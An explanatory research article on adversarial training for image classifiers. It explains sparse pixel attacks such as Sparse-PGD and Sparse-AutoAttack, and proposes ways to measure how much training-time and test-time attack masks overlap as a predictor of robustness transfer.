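# Overlap between training-time and test-time adversarial perturbations as a predictor of robustness transfer

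## Adversarial training and the transfer of robustness between attacks

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist inputs altered to fool it. An attack algorithm alters each training example to push the current model towards a wrong answer, and the model learns to classify the altered example correctly. This protects best against the attack used in training. It sometimes also protects against quite different attacks, and researchers would like to predict when it will. One proposed predictor is the overlap between the training and test attacks, which is the extent to which they change the same pixels of an image, bytes of a file or words of a text. Few experiments have measured this overlap directly, and most of those concern attacks that change only a few pixels.

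### Perturbations and budgets

An image classifier takes a list of pixel brightness values and returns a label. An adversarial perturbation, written δ, is a second list of the same length that an attacker adds to the input x so that the model mislabels x + δ. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls the altered input an adversarial example and requires that it stay similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance. The attacker knows the model fully in a white-box attack, but in a black-box attack knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs.

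Researchers usually quantify the similarity requirement in one of four ways. For example, suppose a greyscale image has four pixels, with brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), given by x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4). The attacker adds δ = (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0), which gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4).

| Norm | What it measures | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of non-zero entries | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute values | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
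| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute value | 0.4 |

By comparison, the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is smaller in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but an attacker allowed to change only two pixels could not use it.

The budget, ε, is the limit on the chosen norm. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, write the set of allowed perturbations as

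$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,\; 0 \le x+\delta \le 1\},$$

where p is 0, 1, 2 or ∞ and the second condition keeps every pixel within the valid range. Their experiments, like many in this field, use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so 3,072 numbers in all. For this dataset they list 360, 24, 0.5 and 8/255 as common budgets in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The figure of 360 counts channel values and corresponds to 120 pixels. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, count pixels instead, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its channels changes. Their usual test budget on CIFAR-10 is 20 pixels, about 2% of the image.

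These budgets allow very different perturbations. An attack that shifts all 3,072 numbers by the full 8/255 has an ℓ1 norm of about 96, four times the ℓ1 budget. Changing one channel of one pixel from 0 to 1 is about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget but uses only one pixel of a 20-pixel budget. A sparse attack, or ℓ0 attack, limits the number of positions it changes. A dense attack changes nearly every position by a small amount, as ℓ∞ attacks typically do.

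ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling a perturbation doubles the other three measures but doesn't change the number of changed pixels. The set of perturbations within an ℓ0 budget is also non-convex, meaning that the average of two allowed perturbations can exceed the budget. For example, if one perturbation changes pixels 2 and 3 and another changes pixels 1 and 4, each respects a two-pixel budget, but their average changes all four pixels. Standard gradient methods work poorly on non-convex sets. The ℓ1 budget is the nearest convex substitute, though as Zhong and Liu point out, it does not guarantee sparse perturbations.

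### Where and how much

Any perturbation carries two kinds of information: which positions it changes, and what it does to them. Zhong and Liu separate the two by writing

$$\delta = p \odot m.$$

Here m is the mask, which is 1 at each position the attack changes and 0 elsewhere, p holds the values, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the four-pixel example, m = (0, 1, 1, 0) and p could be (0.1, 0.3, −0.4, 0.2). The first and last entries of p have no effect because the mask multiplies them by zero. For a colour image, each pixel has one entry in the mask and three in p. The budget limits only the mask, which may contain at most ε ones. The values just have to keep the image within its valid range.

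An earlier attack, *SAIF* (2022), also separated the perturbation into a mask and values, with an additional ℓ∞ limit on the values. *SAIF* lists as one advantage that the mask shows people which pixels of an image are vulnerable. The mask also allows two sparse attacks to be compared by position. This comparison means little for dense attacks because their masks consist almost entirely of ones, so any two masks coincide nearly everywhere, whatever the values are.

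### Training as a minimum over a maximum

The standard formulation of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

θ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts. D is the distribution of examples, x is an input and y its correct label, and 𝔼 is the average over such pairs. L is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most for each input. Training then adjusts the weights to keep the average of these worst-case losses small, which is the outer minimisation.

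In practice the two alternate. For each small batch of examples, the training program runs an attack against the current weights, replaces the examples with their altered versions, and updates the weights on those. The usual dense attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random perturbation and repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

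The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises, α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest point of S whenever the step leaves it.

A small loss at the true inner maximum would rule out any successful attack within S. No practical attack is guaranteed to reach that maximum, so the protection depends on how close the training attack comes. For ℓ∞ perturbations, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of five images, found that the final losses lay close together, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find a much higher loss. If they are right, protection should carry over from one gradient-based algorithm to another as long as both search the same set.

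Robustness can transfer less well between sparse attacks. Zhong and Liu tested a network trained on PGD₀, an adaptation of PGD to the ℓ0 budget. With 20 pixels allowed, it classified 56.0% of test images correctly under PGD₀ and 2.4% under Sparse-AutoAttack, their combination of three stronger runs. So even with the same norm and budget, robustness to one attack algorithm does not ensure robustness to another. If the test attack draws from a different set of perturbations, the adversarial training formulation gives no guarantee of robustness.

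### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. For N test inputs and a test attack B,

$$R_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i^B) = y_i\big],$$

where f is the model's answer, δᵢᴮ is the perturbation that B produces for input i, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, work with the complementary quantity, the adversarial error rate, which assumes the worst perturbation in the allowed set. A real attack misses some harmful perturbations, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share of inputs that are safe within the budget.

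Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim, and its value depends on which inputs are counted. One network in Zhong and Liu's tests classifies 84.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 54.5% under a sparse attack named SparseFool. Counted over all images, the success rate is 45.5%, which is the model's error rate under attack. Counted over only the images the model originally classified correctly, it is about 36%, assuming that the attack never corrects a mistake. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) defines success as the fall in accuracy, which for this network would be 30.1 points.

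The attack's aim also matters. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses targeted attacks, which are designed to make the model output one particular wrong label, drawn at random from 99. An attack that misses its target can still lower accuracy by causing a different wrong label.

### Robustness transfer

Call the attack that generates the training examples A, the training attack, and the attack that evaluates the finished model B, the test attack. Let θ_A be the weights after adversarial training on A, and θ₀ the weights after ordinary training on unaltered images. Robustness transfer from A to B is then

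$$T(A \to B) = R_B(\theta_A) - R_B(\theta_0).$$

A and B may be different algorithms or the same algorithm with different budgets. The subtraction is needed because a model with no adversarial training still classifies many inputs correctly under a weak test attack, and that accuracy should not be attributed to training on A.

Zhong and Liu's results allow a worked case. They compare an ordinary ResNet-18, a common image network, with a publicly available ResNet-18 from an ℓ∞ adversarial training scheme called PORT, with budget 8/255. Under SparseFool the ordinary network scores 17.5% and the PORT network 54.5%, so the transfer is 54.5 − 17.5 = 37.0 points. Other sparse attacks with the same 20-pixel limit give other answers:

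| Test attack | Ordinary training (%) | ℓ∞ training (%) | Transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 17.5 | 54.5 | +37.0 |
| PGD₀ | 0.4 | 21.4 | +21.0 |
| Sparse-RS | 0.0 | 8.5 | +8.5 |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 0.0 | 6.7 | +6.7 |

The two networks are the same in every row. At least 47.8% of the test images are classified correctly under SparseFool but misclassified under Sparse-AutoAttack, which means that a harmful 20-pixel perturbation existed for those images and SparseFool did not find it. Much of the 37-point gain therefore reflects the weakness of SparseFool as a test attack. The remaining 6.7 points are modest compared with the results of training directly on a sparse attack. Zhong and Liu's two training methods reach 36.2% and 61.7% under Sparse-AutoAttack on a closely related network. PORT also draws training images from a proxy distribution, a model of the original data,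 so the comparison changes the data as well as the attack. Holding the data fixed would give a cleaner estimate of transfer.

Transfer also varies with the norm. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) reports that an ℓ∞-trained network on CIFAR-10 had robust accuracy of 48.1% under ℓ∞ attacks (budget 8/255), 59.8% under ℓ2 attacks (budget 0.5) and 7.7% under ℓ1 attacks (budget 12). The budgets are not of equal strength, so the higher ℓ2 figure does not mean that the network resists ℓ2 attacks better in general. Croce and Hein consider the poor ℓ1 result reasonable because ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks generate very different perturbations, with ℓ2 somewhere in between.

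Transfer can even be negative. Kang and colleagues trained networks on five types of attack over a range of perturbation budgets and tested every network against every attack. Training on strong elastic deformations, which shift parts of the image, generally improved accuracy against them and reduced it against all the other types. Testing each attack at a single budget would have missed this effect, so they recommend testing over a range.

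Tramèr and Boneh show that the conflict between robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations is unavoidable in some settings. In their artificial two-class problem, each input has one strong feature that usually matches the label and many noisy features that are each weakly correlated with it. A small ℓ∞ perturbation can reverse all of these weak correlations but cannot flip the strong feature. An ℓ1 perturbation can flip the strong feature by changing only that feature. At the perturbation budgets they consider, no classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is lower than the one half achieved by always guessing the same class. They caution that the problem is much simpler than real data.

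### Other meanings of "transfer" and "overlap"

In the literature, "transfer" more often means the transferability of adversarial examples between models. An attacker computes a perturbation on a surrogate model, whose weights are available, and applies it unchanged to a target model, whose weights are not. In robustness transfer, the attack changes between training and testing. A careful evaluator computes the test attack afresh against the trained model, so its mask can change in response to the training.

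Adversarial training can harden a model against direct attack while making it a better source of attacks on other models. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared adversarial examples from ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates. Against adversarially trained targets, examples from ordinary surrogates left average accuracy at 48.1%, while those from adversarially trained surrogates reduced it to 13.2%.

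Richards and colleagues study a different kind of overlap, between the training data or classes of the attacker's surrogate and those of the victim's model. They varied the shared portion from none to all and found that attack success did not rise with it as one would expect, and that the pattern differed between datasets. Their result does not show whether two attacks change the same pixels. Croce and Hein also speak of transferring robustness when they briefly retrain a robust model on attacks in a new norm. Because the new attack is then part of the training, the gain is not robustness transfer as defined above.

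### Positions or values

Two sparse attacks can differ in their masks, their values, or both, and some evidence suggests that the masks affect what training achieves. Zhong and colleagues trained a network on a sparse attack reduced to a single step. With 20 pixels allowed, the network classified 90.4% of images correctly under the one-step attack, compared with 77.5% of unaltered images and 0.0% under Sparse-AutoAttack. When they scaled the one-step perturbations towards zero, changing the values but not the masks, accuracy never fell below 69.1%. The perturbations from the two attacks were also far apart in ℓ0 distance. They infer that the main problem with the training attack was poor positions rather than poor values.

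That inference concerns only one way in which training fails. It does not establish that a training attack that changed the right positions would have succeeded, but it does make it worth testing whether training on one attack protects against another that changes the same positions.

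## How a sparse attack chooses which pixels to change

A sparse attack must settle which pixels to change and what colour to give each one. With a budget of 20 pixels on a 32 × 32 image, the number of ways to pick the pixels is

$$\binom{1024}{20} = \frac{1024!}{20!\;1004!} \approx 5.5\times 10^{41}.$$

Attacks commonly stop after about 10,000 trials per image, so they can test only a minute fraction of these masks.

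In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on which others have changed, so the 20 strongest single pixels need not form the strongest set. If each pixel had its own fixed effect on the loss, the large number of possible sets would not matter, because an attacker could measure the 1,024 effects separately and take the 20 largest. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that this method solves the problem exactly for a linear model whose weights the attacker knows. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) describes fooling a network with as few pixels as possible as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

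Gradients are less helpful for sparse attacks than for dense ones, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and a sparse attack may turn a black pixel white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel to the mask part-way through an attack. On nine CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ or ℓ2 adversarial training, the correlation between the two was only 0.10 to 0.28.

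The search is feasible because many masks may work, and an attacker doesn't need the best one. In the same paper's simplified model, 50 of the 1,024 pixels are helpful, and a 20-pixel mask succeeds if it contains at least 10 of them. A random mask succeeds at most about once in 70 million tries. Swapping one pixel at a time and keeping only the swaps that help succeeds after about 300 steps on average. Roughly 2 × 10³³ different masks succeed, and some pairs have no pixels in common.

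### Earlier methods

PGD₀, the adaptation of PGD by Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, takes a gradient step on every pixel and then cuts the result back to the budget. Suppose the step moves pixel i from its original colour xᵢ to yᵢ, and let zᵢ be the nearest valid colour to yᵢ. The pixel's gain is

$$\phi_i = \|y_i - x_i\|^2 - \|y_i - z_i\|^2.$$

PGD₀ keeps the k pixels with the largest gains, where k is the pixel budget, and resets the rest to their original colours. Which pixels change therefore depends on how far the gradient step moves each one.

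CornerSearch, from the same paper, uses only the model's outputs. It tries every pixel in the eight colours that have each channel at 0 or 1, which takes 8,192 altered images for each CIFAR-10 image. It ranks these one-pixel changes by how far they push the model towards a wrong class, then tests random combinations of the top N. It draws the change at rank i with probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N², so with N = 100 the first is 199 times as likely as the last. The ranking takes more queries for larger images, reaching 401,408 for an ImageNet photograph at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels.

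SparseFool first runs a dense attack to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, where the model's predicted label changes. It treats the boundary there as flat and changes the coordinate with the largest weight until the image reaches the boundary. If that coordinate reaches the limit of its range first, SparseFool moves on to the one with the next largest weight. If the label still hasn't changed, it approximates the boundary again from the new image. SparseFool has no fixed pixel budget, so Zhong and Liu cut its perturbations to 20 pixels for their tests. They note that this weakens the attack drastically, which helps explain why it failed on so many images in their test of the ℓ∞-trained network.

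Sparse-RS is a random search that also needs only the model's outputs. It starts with k random pixels in random extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of them for random pixels outside the current set, colours the new ones at random, and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. The number of pixels swapped falls over time, from eight to one at the setting Zhong and Liu use for 20 pixels.

Sparse-RS ignores gradients, but it was stronger than PGD₀ in tests on two ordinary ImageNet networks. With 50 pixels allowed, Croce and colleagues measured error rates of 98.2% and 95.8% under Sparse-RS, compared with 87.0% and 81.2% under PGD₀.

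### Sparse-PGD step by step

Each time PGD₀ cuts a perturbation back to the budget, it discards the changes it had made to the unselected pixels. Sparse-PGD (sPGD), Zhong and Liu's white-box attack, instead stores a value p and a score m̃ for every pixel, whether or not the pixel is in the mask. The scores are ordinary real numbers, so gradient steps can adjust them gradually even though the mask contains only zeros and ones. The attack runs as follows:

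1. Draw random values and random scores.
2. Set the mask m to 1 at the ε pixels with the highest scores and to 0 elsewhere.
3. Run the model on x + p ⊙ m and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, ∇L, at every pixel.
4. Move the values by a fixed step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip them so that the image stays valid.
5. Move the scores in the direction that raises the loss, and rebuild the mask.
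6. Stop if the model makes a mistake. If the mask has stayed the same for three steps in a row, draw new random scores. Otherwise return to step 3.

The update in step 5 is

$$\tilde m \leftarrow \tilde m + \beta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla L \odot p \odot \sigma'(\tilde m),$$

where β is the step size and σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so it does not affect which pixels are highest. Its slope is small for scores far from zero, which slows their movement. If g is almost zero, the attack skips the update. The selection in step 2 jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient, so Zhong and Liu leave it out when they calculate g.

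This example shows one step of the attack on the four-pixel image from the previous section, with a two-pixel budget, β = 0.5, and invented scores and gradients.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value p | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Score before | −1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Mask before | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient ∇L | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Score after | −0.96 | 1.07 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
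| Mask after | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Pixel 3 leaves the mask because its stored value is negative while its gradient is positive, so darkening it lowers the loss. Pixel 4 replaces it because its gradient is large and its stored value has the same sign as the gradient. If pixel 4's score had risen only to 0.41, the mask would have stayed the same. Small changes in the scores often leave the mask unchanged, so the attack needs the random restart in step 6.

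The two variants of sPGD differ in step 4. The projected variant multiplies the gradient by the mask, so it updates only the values of pixels currently in the mask. The unprojected variant multiplies it by σ(m̃) instead. Since σ(m̃) is always positive and the update uses only signs, the update moves every pixel's value by a full step unless clipping limits it. With α = 0.25, pixel 4 enters the mask with its old value of 0.2 in the projected variant and with 0.45 in the unprojected one. Zhong and Liu describe the projected variant as better at refining a perturbation and the unprojected variant as better at exploring new ones.

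They also added the attack's components one at a time, testing each version on a network trained against ℓ1 attacks. With PGD₀ without restarts, the network still classified 49.4% of images correctly. Separating the perturbation's values from its mask, without using continuous scores, weakened the attack and raised accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the scores lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and adding random restarts lowered it to 18.1%. Most of the improvement thus came from better searching for pixel positions.

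### Sparse-AutoAttack

Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) runs unprojected sPGD, projected sPGD and Sparse-RS in turn, each for up to 10,000 iterations. Once one attack fools the model on an image, the later ones skip that image. An image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail, so accuracy under sAA cannot exceed accuracy under any single attack.

Accuracy under sAA can be lower than under any of its three attacks alone, because the attacks fail on different images. For the PORT network, Zhong and Liu measured 6.7% under sAA, compared with 14.6%, 9.1% and 8.5% under the three attacks separately. On a network trained with sPGD itself, the two sPGD variants left 81.7% and 84.6% of images correctly classified, but Sparse-RS left only 61.8%. The difference suggests gradient masking, where harmful changes still exist but the model's gradients no longer lead an attack to them. An evaluation using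 only sPGD would have overstated that network's robustness by about 20 percentage points.

sAA misses some harmful perturbations too. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces an attack called GRS, which uses gradients to propose swaps but, like Sparse-RS, keeps only those that improve the loss. Across 13 combinations of CIFAR-10 network and budget, GRS fooled the model in 455 cases where sAA failed, and sAA succeeded in 263 cases where GRS failed.

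### sPGD inside adversarial training

Zhong and Liu's two training methods, sAT and sTRADES, both run sPGD on every batch of training images. sAT then updates the weights on the altered images, as in standard adversarial training. sTRADES updates them using the loss from an existing method, TRADES, which combines the ordinary loss on the unaltered image with a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the unaltered and altered images. sTRADES uses this combined loss only for the weight update, and sPGD still searches for perturbations using the ordinary classification loss.

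To keep training affordable, Zhong and Liu allow sPGD only 20 steps. Sparse-RS is too slow for this purpose, and when they trained with 20 steps of it the resulting robustness was negligible. They also make three changes to sPGD:

- **Gradient variant.** Each batch uses the projected or unprojected variant at random. For sTRADES, this gave 61.7% accuracy under sAA, compared with 41.5% for always using the projected variant, 39.4% for always using the unprojected one, and 51.5% for alternating every five epochs (passes through the training data).
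- **Restart rule.** sPGD draws new scores only after the mask has stayed the same for 10 steps, since frequent restarts would waste a short search. Restarting after three steps reduced accuracy from 61.7% to 51.7%.
- **Budget.** The training attack may change more pixels than the test attack. For a 20-pixel test, the best of the budgets they tried for sTRADES was 120 pixels.

Mixing the gradient variants might help because it exposes the model to a wider range of pixel positions. However, Zhong and Liu did not compare the masks, and the variants also produce different perturbation values, which could also explain the benefit.

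### Where two masks can differ

The number of steps affects how much the random start matters. At sPGD's default step size, one update changes the scores by a root mean square of 0.25. If the starting scores differ from each other by much more than that, the random start may determine many of the pixels in a one-step mask. Longer attacks have more steps in which to correct poor choices, which fits Zhong and colleagues' view that one-step training fails mainly because the attack picks poor pixel positions.

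Two runs of the same attack can also end with different masks if they start from different random scores or pixels. An experiment with an earlier version of GRS suggests that the start matters: two runs of 10,000 steps from different starts together achieved a higher success rate than one run of 23,000 steps on 9 of 13 configurations, with less computation. The experiment doesn't show how many pixels the two runs shared.

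Changing the pixel budget can also change which pixels the attack selects. If two attacks with budgets of 20 and 120 pixels start with the same scores, the smaller mask initially lies inside the larger one. But the attacks then produce different images, which lead to different gradients and different score updates. After several steps, the smaller mask may include pixels outside the larger one.

Gradient attacks and black-box searches also select pixels by different criteria. sPGD accepts each update even if the loss gets worse, whereas Sparse-RS tests each swap before keeping it. Across five ImageNet networks, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a rank correlation of only 0.06 to 0.12 between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel. An attack that follows the gradient's ranking would therefore often add different pixels from one that checks the loss. sAA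 combines both kinds of search, so the attack that produces its mask varies from image to image.

Training can change which pixels the mask selects, even when the attack stays the same. In a few example images from a network trained with sAT, Zhong and Liu observed that successful perturbations lay mostly on the foreground object. This is a visual impression, but it fits how sPGD works, since the mask scores depend on the current model's gradients.

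An overlap measurement reflects all these differences at once, so low overlap between two attacks could come from their random starts alone. Comparing repeated runs of each attack on the same model would show how much the random starts reduce the overlap.

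## How overlap is computed

For a single image, let S be the set of pixels that the training attack changes and T the set that the test attack changes. Both attacks change the pixels in the intersection, S ∩ T, and at least one of them changes each pixel in the union, S ∪ T. If |S| is the number of pixels in S, the simplest measures of overlap are

$$\text{overlap rate} = \frac{|S\cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{share of the training mask} = \frac{|S\cap T|}{|S|},$$

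$$\text{Jaccard index} = \frac{|S\cap T|}{|S\cup T|}, \qquad \text{Dice coefficient} = \frac{2\,|S\cap T|}{|S|+|T|}.$$

The measures differ only in their denominators. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, the test attack changes 20 of them, and the training attack changes 8 of those 20. The table gives the results when the training attack changes 20 pixels in total and when it changes 120.

| Measure | Training mask of 20 | Training mask of 120 |
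|---|---|---|
| Overlap rate | 8/20 = 0.40 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Share of the training mask | 8/20 = 0.40 | 8/120 = 0.067 |
| Jaccard index | 8/32 = 0.25 | 8/132 = 0.061 |
| Dice coefficient | 16/40 = 0.40 | 16/140 = 0.114 |

When the mask sizes are fixed, all four measures rank pairs of masks in the same order, so the choice of measure matters mainly when the training budget varies. If the training mask has 120 pixels and the test mask T has 20, the Jaccard index can't exceed 20/120, or 0.167, even if the training attack changes every pixel in T. Extra pixels in the training mask lower the index, though they needn't make the training any less useful.

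The overlap rate suits robustness transfer better because it gives the share of the test attack's pixels that the training attack also changes. But it doesn't account for pixels that only the training attack changes, so a training attack that changed all 1,024 pixels would have an overlap rate of 1 with any test attack.

### The published measures

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025 conference version) plots a "location overlapping rate" between a training attack and Sparse-AutoAttack. Neither the caption nor the discussion gives a formula, but the axis label shows division by the test budget of 20 pixels, so the rate is |S ∩ T|/ε_test.

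The published rate equals the overlap rate if the test attack uses its whole budget, as sPGD does. The two may differ if the test attack can stop at fewer pixels. For example, if it changes 10 pixels out of an allowed 20 and the training attack also changes those 10, the overlap rate is 1 but the published rate is 0.5.

The plot's caption gives the training attack as 20-step sPGD, but the paper's discussion of the plot refers to a one-step attack. A one-step mask depends much more on its random start, so the two attacks could differ quite a bit in their overlap with Sparse-AutoAttack.

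In a companion plot, Zhong and colleagues compare one-step sPGD with Sparse-AutoAttack using a normalised ℓ0 distance,

$$d = \frac{\|\delta_{\text{train}} - \delta_{\text{sAA}}\|_0}{\epsilon_{\text{train}}}.$$

The numerator is the number of pixels at which the two perturbations differ. This includes pixels that only one attack changes and pixels that both attacks change differently. The distance therefore mixes differences in position with differences in value.

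The two can be partly separated. Suppose both masks contain k pixels, n of which they share, and the attacks make exactly the same change at c of the shared pixels. Then 2(k − n) pixels are in only one mask, and n − c shared pixels have different values, so

$$d = \frac{2(k-n) + (n-c)}{k} = 2 - \frac{n}{k} - \frac{c}{k}.$$

Here n/k is the overlap rate, which we can call o. Since c lies between 0 and n,

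$$1 - \frac{d}{2} \;\le\; o \;\le\; 2 - d.$$

The four-pixel image from the first section shows why the distance alone can mislead. Its perturbation, δ = (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0), changes two pixels.

| Second perturbation | Overlap rate with δ | Normalised ℓ0 distance from δ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.2, 0.1, 0) | 1.0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0, −0.4, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0.3) | 0 | 2 |

The perturbations in the top two rows are equally far from δ, although one changes the same pixels as δ and the other changes only one of those pixels. But a distance above 1 shows that the masks differ, because two perturbations with the same mask can't be more than 1 apart. Zhong and colleagues' axis runs from 1.75 to 2, which implies an overlap rate of at most 0.25 and supports their view that the two attacks choose mostly different pixels.

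Distances that large also imply that the two attacks had similar budgets. If the training attack had changed 120 pixels and Sparse-AutoAttack only 20, the distance could not have exceeded 140/120, or about 1.17. But in the overlap plot, the test budget stays at 20 pixels while the training budget varies, so the distances can't be converted directly into the overlap rates in that plot.

It is clearer to compute the overlap of the masks first and then compare values only at the shared pixels. For example, an experimenter could report how often both attacks move a colour channel in the same direction there.

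### Chance overlap

Some overlap arises even when two masks are unrelated. Suppose the training attack picked its pixels uniformly at random. Each pixel in T would then have a probability of |S|/1,024 of also being in S. The expected number of shared pixels is |T| × |S|/1,024, and dividing by |T| gives

$$\text{chance overlap} = \frac{|S|}{1024}.$$

The size of the test mask cancels out, so chance overlap depends only on the training budget. A corrected rate measures how far the overlap rate o rises above chance overlap, c₀, as a share of the largest possible rise:

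$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{o - c_0}{1 - c_0}.$$

The corrected rate is 0 when the masks share as many pixels as expected by chance, negative when they share fewer, and 1 when S contains all of T. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement between two raters, has the same form.

Zhong and colleagues plot training budgets of 20, 80 and 120 pixels. If the training attack changed 8 of the 20 test pixels at each budget, the corrected rates would be:

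| Training budget | Expected shared pixels | Chance overlap | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.39 | 2.0% | 0.39 |
| 80 | 1.56 | 7.8% | 0.35 |
| 120 | 2.34 | 11.7% | 0.32 |

Zhong and colleagues observe more overlap at larger training budgets and infer that a larger budget partly makes up for an attack's poor choice of pixels. Part of this increase would occur even with random masks, since chance overlap rises by almost 10 percentage points between budgets of 20 and 120. That part may still help the defender, because the model trains on changes to more of the pixels that the test attack will use, but it is not evidence that the two attacks prefer the same pixels.

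The number of shared pixels also varies by chance from image to image. For random masks it follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

$$P(n) = \frac{\binom{|S|}{n}\binom{1024-|S|}{|T|-n}}{\binom{1024}{|T|}}.$$

Two random 20-pixel masks share no pixels about 67% of the time. The probability that they share at least 8 is about one in two billion. If the training mask has 120 pixels, that probability rises to about one in a thousand, so in a test set of 10,000 images, about ten would reach 8 shared pixels by chance.

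Chance overlap is far higher for dense perturbations. *AutoAdversary* (2022) introduces a sparse attack that generates its mask with a neural network, and also tests a simpler variant that penalises the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation. That variant still changed 79% of the input's values on average, so a random sparse mask would have an expected overlap rate of 79% with it.

### Masks from different images

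Uniform chance is a weak baseline because sparse attacks don't choose pixels uniformly. *AutoAdversary* tests random selection by picking pixels at random and running a dense attack on only those pixels. The attack succeeded 23.38% of the time, and the paper concludes that the pixels its method perturbs are not random.

Attacks often concentrate on the object in an image. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) compares perturbations with class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image most relevant to a network's classification. In its examples, perturbations limited to a few groups of pixels covered the most discriminative areas of the objects. When the limit applied to individual pixels instead, the attack sometimes changed pixels outside the object because that was more effective.

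Two attacks that both favour the object will share more pixels than two random masks, even if they have nothing else in common. Photographs also tend to show their subject near the centre, so masks from entirely different photographs may overlap as well. A better baseline measures this directly, by comparing the training mask from one image with the test mask from another. For N images,

$$B = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{|S_i \cap T_j|}{|T_j|}.$$

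The baseline can be much higher than uniform chance. Suppose both attacks choose pixels at random, but only from the central 16 × 16 square (256 pixels). The baseline is then 20/256, or 0.078, for a 20-pixel training mask and 120/256, or 0.469, for a 120-pixel one. In the 1,024-pixel example, an overlap rate of 0.40 is well above the baseline for the smaller mask but below it for the larger. If B replaces uniform chance in the correction, the corrected rate is 0.35 for the smaller mask and −0.13 for the larger.

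This baseline accounts for the attacks' shared preference for certain parts of the frame, but not for their shared preference for the object's location in each image. A stricter baseline would draw random masks from within the object's outline, or give more weight to pixels that a class activation map highlights. Whether to use it depends on the hypothesis, because if training protects a model by making it less sensitive to changes anywhere on the object, the stricter baseline would subtract part of the effect under study.

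### Repeated runs as a ceiling

Since random starts alone can give two runs of the same attack different masks, an overlap rate of 1 may be unrealistic. Running the test attack twice on the same model and image, with different random seeds, gives a more realistic ceiling. If T and T′ are the two masks, the ceiling C is the average of |T ∩ T′|/|T| over the images. Overlap between the training and test attacks can then be placed between the baseline and the ceiling:

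$$\text{rescaled rate} = \frac{o - B}{C - B}.$$

With an overlap rate of 0.40 and a baseline of 0.08, a ceiling of 0.50 gives a rescaled rate of 0.76, so the two attacks would overlap almost as much as the test attack overlaps with itself. A ceiling of 0.90 gives only 0.39, so most of the disagreement would come from differences between the attacks. If the ceiling is close to the baseline, the rescaled rate is unstable and isn't worth reporting.

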